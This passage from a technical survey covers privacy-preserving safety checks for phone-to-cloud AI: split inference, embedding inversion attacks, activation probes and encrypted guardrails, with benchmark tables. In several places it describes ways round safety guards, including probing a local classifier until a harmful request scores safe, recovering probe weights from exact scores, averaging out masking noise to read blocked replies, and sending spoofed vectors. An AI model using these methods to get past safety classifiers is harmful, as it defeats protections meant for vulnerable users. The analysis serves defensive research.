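| Noise, variance 1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Pruning, half the numbers | 92.9 | 85.5 | 2.36 |
| Pruning, 90% of the numbers | 27.8 | 22.6 | 1.62 |
| PriPert, half the numbers | 37.3 | 30.7 | 2.92 |
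| PriPert, 90% of the numbers | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.34 |

Noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the answers. Pruning half the numbers made the answers noticeably worse, and the attack still recovered most of the text. One reason is that the vectors hold far more data than is needed to identify a token. A vector in Mistral 7B takes up 65,536 bits, but 15 bits are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

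PriPert also sets numbers to zero, but it chooses them by their effect on the attack. It estimates how an error in each number would grow as an attacker works backwards through the device's layers, then zeroes the ones that should push the reconstructed embeddings furthest from the real ones. In the table, PriPert gives a much better trade-off than ordinary pruning.

PriPert worked less well in other tests. With half the numbers removed, the attack's precision was 49.4% on medical questions, whose unusual terms are easier to recover. Privacy and answer quality were both worse with Falcon3-1B, where the attack's precision on general questions was 58.5% and answer quality fell to 1.19. With Qwen3-30B, the attack's precision was 47.8%, and the average rating for accuracy and completeness fell from 3.75 at PriPert's lightest setting to 2.73.

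A reconstruction that recovers little of the text can still reveal a lot. One of Fan and Wang's examples is a question about why people enjoy horror films and roller coasters. After PriPert removed 70% of the numbers, the reconstruction was mostly nonsense but still contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast". A reader might need only "pills" and "tomorrow" from the girl's message to work out what was wrong.

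PriPert's figures may also be too favourable, because the attack in these tests doesn't fully allow for the defence. Fan and Wang are only partly right that it does so by comparing vectors by cosine distance, which they describe as insensitive to numbers set to zero. Cosine distance also depends on the length of the guessed vector, and any value in a zeroed position adds to that length, so the search favours guesses with wrong values there. An attacker who left those positions out of the comparison might recover more. Politis and Pappas found that knowing the defence helps an attacker. When they compressed GPT-2's vectors from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, an attack that took the compression into account still recovered 19% to 69% of tokens, depending on where they split the model.

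Fan and Wang's proof that a large enough change makes a token unrecoverable also contains an error. At best, it shows that the reconstructed embedding has moved by more than half the distance to the nearest other token. If it didn't move toward that token, the original token could still be the closest. They also predicted that removing a layer that scores high on their measure of error magnification would help the attack, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign.

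PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for noise or pruning. Protecting only the privacy-sensitive tokens, about 4% of those in the medical questions, cut this to 1.2 seconds. But GPT-5 picked out those tokens, and the researchers didn't measure how much an attacker could recover when the rest were unprotected. A phone would need its own tool to find them, which would miss some names, as redaction tools do.

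Politis and Pappas tried disguising each activation differently, by blending it with one from an earlier private batch. The attack still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and 48% to 66% of names, though it got at most 1.5% of passages entirely right. Blending also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, by 27% to 32%. Scrambling the activations in a fixed random way hid the text from an attacker who didn't know about the scrambling, but it also largely stopped the model from learning.

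### If the server lacks the device's layers

Cunningham's case for splitting assumes that the server does not have the device's layers. If those layers come from a public model, Cunningham recommends that each organisation fine-tune its own copy. The assumption seldom holds for a safety check. The company that runs the guard usually supplies the app too, so it already has the layers it put on the phone. If the guard is a published model, anyone can download its layers.

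Fine-tuning a model may not change its layers enough to protect the text. Politis and Pappas attacked ten fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and recovered 94.2% of tokens using the original public layers, compared with 94.8% using the exact fine-tuned layers. They fine-tuned each model on only 128 short passages, so heavier training might protect the text better.

A decoder on the server can also recover text from activations without access to the device's layers. Training it requires activations paired with known text, which the company could collect by typing messages into its own app. Cunningham trained a small decoder on about 880 such examples, and it recovered 58.8% of tokens when two blocks ran on the device. The paper's introduction calls reconstruction computationally intractable without the embedding table, but this decoder never used the table. Cunningham calls the result a lower bound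 because the decoder predicted each token separately and had few training examples. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on images that only needs to query the device's layers, without seeing their weights.

Running more blocks on the device reduces how much these attacks recover, by amounts that vary widely between studies:

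| Study and model | Blocks on the device | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang, Qwen3-0.6B, half the numbers pruned | 2, then 7 | 98.9%, then 69.8% |
| Politis and Pappas, GPT-2 | 3, then 6 | 97.4%, then 94.2% |
| Cunningham, Mistral 7B | 2, then 8 | 58.8%, then 34.8% |

The first row probably overstates the benefit of depth, because pruning had already weakened the attack. Cunningham's figures vary by about 10 points between runs, and recovery was no lower with six blocks than with four. Nikolaou and colleagues found that recovery from GPT-2 Small took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first. A deeper cut therefore seems to hinder weaker attacks without removing the information a stronger one could use. It also gives the phone more to store and compute, when the model was split because the phone couldn't run all of it.

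### Splitting a model over the internet

Cunningham's system shows what a split costs over an ordinary connection. A desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks, using 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, and a cloud server runs the other 28. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token requires a trip to the server and back. On average a trip takes 120 milliseconds:

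| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Network | 77 |
| Desktop computer | 26 |
| Cloud server | 16 |
| Packing and unpacking the data | 1 |

That gives 8.3 tokens per second. Cunningham raised this to 9.3 at the best setting by using lookahead decoding, a form of speculative decoding in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them all in one trip. The system accepted about 1.2 tokens per trip. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 8.7 tokens per second. On a faster connection the smaller model reached 13 to 17, but the desktop could run that whole model by itself at about 39, so splitting makes sense only for a model too large for the device.

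A safety check could be faster than a chat because the output is short. Cunningham estimates that processing the prompt adds 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a guard that returns its verdict from a single pass would take little longer. If the guard writes its verdict in ten tokens and each token needs another trip to the server, the check takes more than a second. If the server had the text, the check would need only one trip, and the server would write the ten tokens in about 0.2 seconds at the speed in the table.

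If the desktop runs the last blocks, the server never receives the finished reply. But the server still has the vectors from two blocks before the end, and Cunningham points out that these are as exposed as the vectors from two blocks after the start. In a safety check, a server with a copy of the last blocks could run them and read the verdict.

### Whether a defended verdict would still be right

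As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how any of these defences affects a safety verdict. Fan and Wang rated general and medical answers, Politis and Pappas measured how well a model predicts text, and Cunningham checked only that lookahead decoding produced the same words as ordinary decoding. Splitting is guaranteed to preserve the verdict only if the device sends the activations unchanged, so adding noise or removing numbers may change the verdict.

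A safety check might still work on data too distorted for a chat model to answer well. The guard model only has to choose between a few labels, and the evidence for a label may be spread over several words, whereas an answer has to get many details right. If so, a device could distort the data more for a safety check than for a chat, or even send one short vector for the whole message.

In Fan and Wang's ratings, with PriPert removing half the numbers, Qwen3-0.6B's answers to general questions scored 3.51 for clarity and 3.82 for style, but only 2.33 for accuracy and 1.48 for completeness. The answers were still fluent even though part of the question had been lost. A guard with the same problem might return a well-formed "safe" for a message it had misread, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

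Short disclosures may lose their meaning especially easily. Fan and Wang found that answers to medical questions lost relevance at milder settings than answers to general questions, probably because their meaning is concentrated in a few specialised terms. The girl's message also depends on a few words. PriPert accounts only for how hard the input is to reconstruct, so it could distort "pills" or "tomorrow" as readily as her mother's name.

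The paired test proposed earlier for redaction would also work here, comparing unaltered and defended activations instead of original and redacted text. It would need an attack designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. The attack would be scored on the share of tokens it recovers correctly and on whether it recovers names, ages and the nature of the disclosure.

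## Can one short vector carry the safety judgment?

Split inference sends the server a vector for every token, and those vectors are usually enough to recover the text. The device could instead condense the whole request into a single vector and send only that. The cloud would then run a small classifier on the vector rather than a language model.

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up about 8 kilobytes, however long the request is. The 100-token request in the previous section needed 100 times as much.

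### From a message to a score

The device can make the vector in two common ways. One is to use an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Search engines use such models to match questions to documents. The other is to take a language model's activations at one layer and pool them, usually by averaging over the tokens. If the phone's assistant has already processed the message to answer it, getting these activations takes almost no extra computation.

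The simplest classifier for such a vector is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector x by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The request counts as unsafe if the score s is above a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a probe.

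Averaging the token vectors first gives the same score as running the probe on each token and averaging the results. But if 10 tokens in a 1,000-token conversation reveal the danger, they make up only 1% of the average. More elaborate probes give some tokens more weight or look for the highest-scoring stretch of text. A server can't do either once the device has averaged the vectors.

### A guard built on text embeddings

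LionGuard 2, Tan and colleagues' safety model for Singapore, uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model to turn each text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. A small network then returns a safe-or-unsafe score and scores for six kinds of harm. Tan and colleagues trained the network on 26,207 texts, and retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

On a benchmark in Singlish, Singapore's mix of English with other local languages, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1%. The best commercial system scored 69.6%, and Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 60.6%. LionGuard 2 had an advantage here, since its training data and harm categories were designed for Singapore. General English benchmarks are a fairer comparison:

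| Benchmark | LionGuard 2, F1 (%) | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.5 | 82.2 |
| SORRY-Bench (unsafe prompts only) | 73.7 | 62.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (unsafe prompts only) | 100.0 | 87.6 |

LionGuard 2 has its largest leads on the two benchmarks with no safe prompts, where false alarms can't lower the score. The results are still good for a classifier that never processes the text itself.

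The embedding step handles about 250 tokens per second and the classifier about 15,000, so making the vector takes nearly all the time. In a split between phone and cloud, the phone would make the vector. The paper gives 300 tokens per second for the whole system, which can't be right because the embedding step alone is slower than that.

OpenAI's embedding model runs in the cloud, so these scores don't show what a phone could achieve. Tan and colleagues also trained the classifier on vectors from other models, including BGE-M3, an open model with about 0.6 billion parameters that a phone could probably run. With BGE-M3, F1 fell from 88.1% to 51.9% on Singlish and from 77.0% to 63.2% on their own test set. The loss might be smaller in ordinary English. They also tried the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, but three of its five scores are identical to another model's, which suggests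 a copying error.

### Probes on a language model's activations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic examples to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, then tested them on six other datasets. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their main probe scored 0.916 with activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 0.887 with those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That probe weights the tokens, but a probe that simply averages them did nearly as well.

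Asking the 70B model directly whether a conversation was high-stakes worked better than using a probe. The paper gives its AUC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

The probes did especially badly on texts about mental health, where they scored below almost every language model in the comparison, including models with 1 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. The mental health dataset is the one most like the 15-year-old's message, so the average across all six datasets probably overstates how well a probe would detect her disclosure.

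Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how averaging can make a probe less effective. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large cloud model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a linear probe on the average vector with their chosen probe, which finds the highest-scoring ten-token stretch, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked for a verdict.

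| Error | Average vector (%) | Ten-token stretches (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |

The average vector is only moderately worse on short prompts but nearly useless on very long ones, where the attack is a tiny part of the text. A device could limit this problem by sending a separate vector for each message, but that wouldn't help when no single message is dangerous on its own.

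A more powerful classifier can extract more information from one vector. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters that takes 4,096 activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as input. On harmful replies in BeaverTails, the network had an F1 of 82.7%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, and 71.8% for Llama Guard 2.

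Probes may also do much worse on unfamiliar text. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 90% of the time on ordinary test data but only 65% on data unlike their training examples. Tsatsos found that probes on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. On that test set, their AUC was only 0.03 to 0.20 higher than a simple character-based classifier's, so the probes were partly responding to alarming words.

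All these probes used models too large for most phones. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave only slightly worse results, but a phone's model might have 1 billion.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about a million times less computation than a medium-sized language model, and Kramár and colleagues put the cost saving at more than 10,000 times. Both estimates assume that the main model has already computed the activations. On a phone, this holds only if the local model processes the message anyway. Otherwise the phone has to run the model just for the safety check, which takes roughly 2 billion operations per token for a model with 1 billion parameters.

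### Turning an embedding back into text

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that an embedding often reveals a text's wording as well as its meaning, contrary to a common assumption among developers. Their attack, vec2text, uses two models, as Elaasar and Lopes (2026) explain in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* The first guesses a text from the vector. The attacker then embeds that guess, and the second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct it. After repeated corrections, the best version of the attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

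Elaasar and Lopes ran the attack on newer embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related requests (%) | General requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base (older open model) | 14.8 | 11.1 |

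These rates are lower than 92%, but they don't show that newer models are safer, because the attack made at most five corrections, followed only one guess at a time and was tested on different texts. The high rate for health may come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which the girl's message doesn't contain. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovers names or numbers. The attack would probably have trouble with "Dana Whitcombe", but it could get the name wrong and still reveal the disclosure.

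Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no such training. A language model generates sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The attacker must be able to embed their own texts, which is easy for a company that supplied the phone's embedding model.

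Pooling activations into one vector doesn't necessarily make them safer to send. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's vector alone can in principle identify the whole prompt, although their search method for recovering the prompt also requires the earlier tokens' vectors.

### Changing the embedding before upload

In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration*, Jin, Pang and colleagues (2026) present EntroGuard, a small network that alters an embedding on the device. They trained it against a decoder, a language model that turns embeddings back into text. EntroGuard learns to increase the uncertainty of the decoder's predictions at every layer and to push the decoder's output away from the original text. A second step limits the change to a cosine distance of 0.036 so that a cloud search engine can still use the vector. If the change is smaller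 than that, this step adds random noise.

The table gives results for search questions embedded with Sentence-T5. The meaning score is the share of cases in which another model judges that the original text implies the recovered text, or the reverse. Search quality is NDCG, a measure of how well the relevant documents rank, with a maximum of 1.

| Protection | Recovered exactly (%) | Meaning score | Search quality |
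|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 0.737 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 22.1 | 0.645 | 0.510 |
| EntroGuard | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.493 |

EntroGuard took about 7 milliseconds on a developer board's processor and needed 11 megabytes of storage. It was less effective against vec2text. Exact recovery fell to zero, but the meaning score fell only from 0.48 to 0.23.

The near-zero figures in the table come from decoders trained on unprotected embeddings. A company could run EntroGuard on its own texts and train a new decoder on the results. Jin and colleagues had an attacker retrain this way for ten rounds, but they updated the defence after each round and reported only the leakage after the last update. The paper doesn't show how much an attacker recovers by retraining against the latest version.

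The good search results also show that the protected vector still reveals the subject. A server that can use the vector to find relevant documents can work out from those documents what the message is about. The girl's altered vector would probably still be close to the vectors of other messages about pills and suicide.

Jin and colleagues didn't test EntroGuard on a safety task. For vectors of length 1, a cosine distance of 0.036 is a shift of √(2 × 0.036), or about 0.27, so it could change a linear probe's score by up to 0.27 times the length of the probe's weight vector w. A random shift of that size in 768 dimensions would typically change the score by only about 0.01 times the length of w. EntroGuard's shifts aren't random, so they could affect a verdict much more.

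### A vector made only for the verdict

A safety verdict requires far less detail than a general-purpose embedding, which has to keep many kinds because its developers can't know what people will search for. As Tsatsos points out, a linear probe's score depends only on the part of the vector that lies along the probe's weight vector, w. The device could discard everything else without changing the verdict.

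With one probe for each of eight harms, the device would send eight scores, which contain at most 64 bits at one byte each. A 25-token message takes 375 bits at the 15 bits per token used earlier. Ordinary text is more predictable and needs fewer bits, but someone reading the eight scores would still learn very little about whose pills are in front of the girl. They would learn that her message is probably about self-harm.

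Training a model only for the verdict doesn't guarantee this privacy. For example, Meisenbacher and colleagues' hate-speech classifier still produced vectors that often revealed who wrote a post. To remove this information, developers would have to make the vector very short or penalise the model during training whenever an attacker can recover private details.

### When the cloud classifier adds something

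Sending one vector gives up the benefit of a larger cloud model, because the phone's model does all the language processing. The classifier is also small enough to run on the phone. LionGuard 2's is 3.2 megabytes, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights is about 8 kilobytes. For a single message, running the classifier there gives the same verdict without sending anything.

A company might still want to keep its classifier secret. With a copy of the probe, the man who asks about Laura Finch could try different wordings on his own phone until one scored as safe. If the probe is on a server, he has to submit every attempt, and the company can limit how many he makes. The server should return only a label, because with exact scores he could send 4,097 suitably chosen vectors and solve for every weight and the constant. Keeping the probe secret can't stop a modified app from sending the vector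 of a harmless message instead.

Frequent updates are a weaker reason to run the probe in the cloud. A company can change a cloud classifier within minutes, for example when a new slang term for a drug appears, but a phone can download an 8-kilobyte probe almost as quickly. The cloud version mainly helps with phones that rarely update. These phones may run different local models, and a probe trained on one model might fail on another. Tsatsos found that probes still worked on later models trained from the same base, with AUC changes between −0.015 and +0.053, which suggests that one cloud probe could serve several related versions.

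As with Chrome's scam signals, the server can also combine reports from many users. If hundreds of accounts send nearly identical vectors in one afternoon, they may be using the same new jailbreak or receiving the same scam, which no single phone could detect. The server isn't needed to find patterns in one person's messages over several weeks, because the phone can store its past scores and check them itself.

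Sending less is harder when the server combines signals across users. Eight harm scores are probably too coarse to distinguish a new scam from an old one, so the server would need more detailed vectors and would have to keep them for a while. Those vectors would be easier to turn back into text than the scores.

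## Can a cloud model judge a request it cannot read?

With homomorphic encryption, the phone sends ciphertext, the server runs the safety model on it, and only the phone can decrypt the result. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, tested three guards this way and got the same verdicts as on readable text 99.7% of the time. The two large drawbacks are that one pass through a large model takes between 43 seconds and several minutes on data-centre hardware, and that the company running the guard never learns the verdict.

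### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

A server normally has to decrypt data before it can compute anything from it, but a toy scheme avoids this for addition. Suppose a phone uses a server to add the ages 15 and 42 without revealing either. The phone adds a secret number to each, 700 and 300, and sends 715 and 342. The server returns the sum, 1,057, and the phone subtracts 1,000 to get 57. The scheme fails for multiplication because removing the secret numbers from 715 × 342 takes the phone more work than multiplying 15 by 42.

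Homomorphic encryption supports both operations with a single secret key:

- Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b) decrypts to a + b
- Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b) decrypts to a × b

Here Enc(a) is the ciphertext of a, and ⊕ and ⊗ are the operations the server performs on ciphertexts. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so the server can compute most of a safety model with these two operations.

Encrypted language models usually use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works on real numbers and gives approximate results. One ciphertext typically holds 32,768 numbers in separate slots, and the server adds or multiplies all the slots at once. The server can also shift every number by a fixed number of slots, an operation called rotation, which lets it combine numbers from different slots.

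For example, the server could compute a linear probe's score on an encrypted vector of 4,096 numbers with few operations. It would multiply the slots by the probe's weights, then rotate and add 12 times, doubling the number of terms in the sum each time (2¹² = 4,096).

### Comparisons and softmax

A guard has to compare its score with a threshold, and a comparison is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Because the server can't read the encrypted score, it approximates the comparison with a polynomial, a formula made only of additions and multiplications, that comes out close to 1 for positive inputs and close to −1 for negative ones. Min and colleagues apply polynomials of degree 15, 27 and 29 in turn, for an overall degree of 11,745. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so this comparison needs at least 14 multiplications in a row.

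Softmax has the same problem. Every attention layer uses it to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) ÷ (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, replace the exponential with

e^x ≈ (1 + x/2^r)^(2^r)

which the server computes by squaring r times. With r = 7, the formula gives 2.708 for e, whose true value is 2.718. For the division, they use a method that improves an estimate by repeated multiplication, and they found that it needs at least ten rounds. The whole softmax takes about 20 multiplications in a row.

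These polynomials are accurate only within a chosen range, and a wider range requires a higher degree. Zhang and colleagues found that the inputs to one function in BERT ran from −20 to 10, whereas an earlier system had allowed only −8 to 8. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, set their ranges from ordinary text and add a safety margin, because a new input might still fall outside them. Out-of-range values could matter more for a guard than for a chatbot, because attackers write prompts unlike ordinary text. A prompt that pushed a value out of range could produce a meaningless verdict without anyone at the company noticing. The high agreement in Min and colleagues' tests suggests that this seldom happened with the attacks they used.

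### Why bootstrapping takes so long

A ciphertext contains a small random error that helps hide the message, and it allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before decryption fails. Min and colleagues' ciphertexts allow 17 multiplications in a row, but a large model needs far more. In Fan and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B, the polynomials alone require 1,290.

Bootstrapping restores the allowance. In effect, the server runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext using an encrypted copy of the secret key, which produces a fresh ciphertext of the same numbers. The server never has access to the unencrypted key or numbers, but bootstrapping itself takes many multiplications and rotations.

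*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time for one bootstrap to 7.5 milliseconds, using several graphics processors, but a language model needs a great many bootstraps. In Zhang and colleagues' encrypted BERT, bootstrapping takes about 104 of the 141 seconds per message.

Encryption also inflates the data. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the weights of Llama-3-8B would take up 112 terabytes in the form the server needs, although their compression reduces this by a factor of more than 100. The server also needs evaluation keys, which let it rotate and multiply ciphertexts without being able to decrypt them. These usually total 10 to 50 gigabytes and must come from the phone, which holds the secret key. Uploading 10 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second would take more than two hours. The phone would do this only once for each key and might be able to send the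 keys in a more compact form.

### Splitting the request between servers

Secure multi-party computation hides the request by splitting it into shares held by different machines. To share the number 15, the phone could send 940 to one server and −925 to another. Each share looks random on its own. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for each multiplication. If the two operators combine their shares, they can read everything, so the phone's owner has to trust them not to collude. The phone can hold one of the shares itself, which removes the need for a second company, but it then has to stay online, compute alongside the server and exchange large amounts of data (Yu, Soto and colleagues, *Cachemir*, 2026). BumbleBee, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, takes about eight minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter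 model, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026).

### A reply that the guard can block

Min and colleagues start from a problem that encryption creates. If a cloud chatbot answers encrypted prompts, the company can't see when someone asks for something dangerous, and it can't see the chatbot's answer either. Their system, HE-Guardrail, lets an encrypted guard block the answer:

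1. The phone encrypts the prompt and sends it.
2. The server runs the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ciphertext. A guard computes an encrypted safety score p, where a higher score means a safer prompt.
3. The server compares p with a threshold δ by computing an encrypted gate, g = (1 + sgn(p − δ)) ÷ 2, where sgn is the polynomial that approximates a comparison. The gate is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one.
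4. The server combines the chatbot's answer Y with a fixed refusal R, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and adds some masking noise:

 Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

5. The phone decrypts Z and displays the result.

Z contains the answer if g is 1 and the refusal if g is 0. The server does the same arithmetic in both cases and cannot determine which one it has sent. Blocking a prompt also saves no computation, because the server has to generate the whole answer before multiplying it by a value close to zero.

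The noise is there because g is never exactly 0. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens. The system represents each token as a list of four numbers, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the chatbot's next token is the first in the vocabulary, the refusal's next token is the fourth, and g = 0.01:

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
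|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| gY + (1 − g)R | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Random numbers ξ | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Z, with noise (1 − g)ξ | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

The phone displays the token with the highest number, which is the fourth, so the user sees the refusal. Without noise, a modified app could look for the small 0.01 and learn that the blocked answer used token 1. By doing this at every position, it could recover the whole answer. In the last row, the noise gives token 3 a higher number than token 1, so token 1 no longer stands out. For a safe prompt, 1 − g is close to 0, so the noise almost disappears.

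The paper doesn't test two likely gaps in this protection. The server draws new noise for every reply, so someone could average the noise away by sending the same prompt many times. With noise of about 0.1 and a trace of 0.01, a hundred repeats would reduce the noise to the size of the trace, and a few thousand would probably expose it. Borderline prompts are a bigger concern. If the score were so close to the threshold that g was 0.4, the same random numbers would give 0.47 for token 1 and 0.57 for token 4. An ordinary app would show the refusal, but a modified one could easily read the answer. The polynomial is steep around the threshold, so few prompts should fall in this range.

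### Three guards compared

Min and colleagues tested three guards. One of them, Llama Guard 3-8B, judges the prompt separately from the chatbot. The server compares the guard's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", and it can skip the final softmax because softmax doesn't change which score is higher.

JBShield takes the last token's activation vector from the chatbot's final layer and measures how far it points in two directions, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. It blocks the prompt only if both values exceed their thresholds. The method is similar to a pair of linear probes.

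GradSafe measures how the chatbot's weights would have to change to make it more likely to comply with the prompt. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar patterns of change, so GradSafe compares each new pattern with stored examples. The server has to run the chatbot's layers backwards under encryption to compute the pattern.

The six attack sets contained 2,215 prompts or conversations and covered manual, optimisation-based, implicit and multi-turn attacks. An attack succeeded if the guard let it through and the chatbot then gave a harmful answer. Without a guard, the average success rate was 11.0%, because the chatbot refused most requests by itself.

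| Result | Llama Guard 3-8B | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success (%) | 7.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Attacks that passed the guard, average (%) | 38.7 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Multi-turn attacks that passed the guard (%) | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Harmless prompts refused (%) | 1.83 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Extra graphics memory (GiB) | about 140 | about 5 | about 110 |

Only Llama Guard made a noticeable difference. On one set of optimisation-based attacks, it reduced the success rate from 13% to 2%. The averages across sets give a set of 100 attacks the same weight as a set of 1,000. If every attack counts equally, Llama Guard reduced the success rate from about 13.4% to 10.2%. JBShield blocked almost a quarter of attacks on average without lowering the success rate in any set, so it apparently blocked only attacks that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

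Encryption caused little of this weakness. The 99.7% agreement means that the same guards would have made nearly the same mistakes on readable text. This is strong evidence that encryption preserves a guard's judgment, and researchers have yet to make the same comparison for redacted prompts or distorted activations. However, the figure doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. The tests also contained no messages like the 15-year-old's, which is a disclosure rather than the kind of jailbreak JBShield looks for.

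Running Llama Guard as a separate model takes enough extra memory to require a second graphics processor. Min and colleagues also found a way to avoid using more memory by putting the chatbot's data and the guard's data in different slots of the same ciphertexts, but the server can then handle only eight requests at a time instead of 16.

### How long an encrypted verdict takes

Min and colleagues report that all three guards added zero latency, but this is true only in comparison with an already extremely slow chatbot. Each guard runs on one Nvidia H200 processor and finishes before the chatbot, running on another, has written a 200-token reply. The paper gives no times in seconds for either.

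Yu and colleagues' system, one of the few that can generate text under encryption, takes just under 100 seconds per token with Llama-3-8B on a graphics processor. At that speed, a 200-token reply would take about five and a half hours, so a guard could run for hours without adding latency by this measure.

If a phone needs only a safety verdict, the server could run the guard without the encrypted chatbot. The guard has to process the prompt once and compare two scores. The closest measurements are for models processing a prompt without writing a reply. The table compares them with BERT-base, a classifier with about 110 million parameters, and includes times for THOR, an earlier system. The BERT times from Zhang and colleagues and the Llama times from Fan and colleagues are for 128 tokens.

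| Model and task | Source of the figure | Hardware | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, THOR | Zhang and colleagues | One A100 | 602 |
| BERT-base, MOAI | Zhang and colleagues | One A100 | 284 |
| BERT-base, MOAI | Zhang and colleagues | One H200 | 141 |
| BERT-base, Cerium | Jayashankar and colleagues | Several processors | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B processes a prompt, THOR's method | Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 1,652 |
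| Llama-3-8B processes a prompt, Themis | Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366 |
| Llama-3-8B processes a prompt, Cerium | Jayashankar and colleagues | Several processors | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B writes one token, Cachemir | Yu and colleagues | Graphics processor | under 100 |

MOAI's times understate how long a single request takes because they are averages over a batch of 256 messages that share the same ciphertexts. A single message would take about as long as the full batch, roughly ten hours on the H200. Min and colleagues note that data packed this way must share one key, so a company can't fill the batch with messages from 256 users who each have their own key.

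The time Fan and colleagues report for Themis covers all 32 layers of the model in sequence but excludes encryption on the user's device. Their preprint is also unfinished. On readable text, the polynomials barely affect the model's quality, raising perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, but the corresponding result for encrypted text is still blank.

Zhang and colleagues report that on a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, BERT was right 93.8% of the time with encrypted input and 93.9% with readable input. Encryption changed only four of about 1,800 verdicts. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on the same test and by 2.0 on a harder test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Small classifiers thus seem to lose no more accuracy under encryption than large models do.

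Cerium runs BERT about five times as fast as Llama-3-8B, although BERT has only about a seventieth of the parameters. But a phone can run a model of BERT's size by itself, so sending an encrypted message to one in the cloud makes sense only if the company wants to keep the classifier secret. Encryption is most useful for models that are too large for the phone, and those are the slowest to run under encryption.

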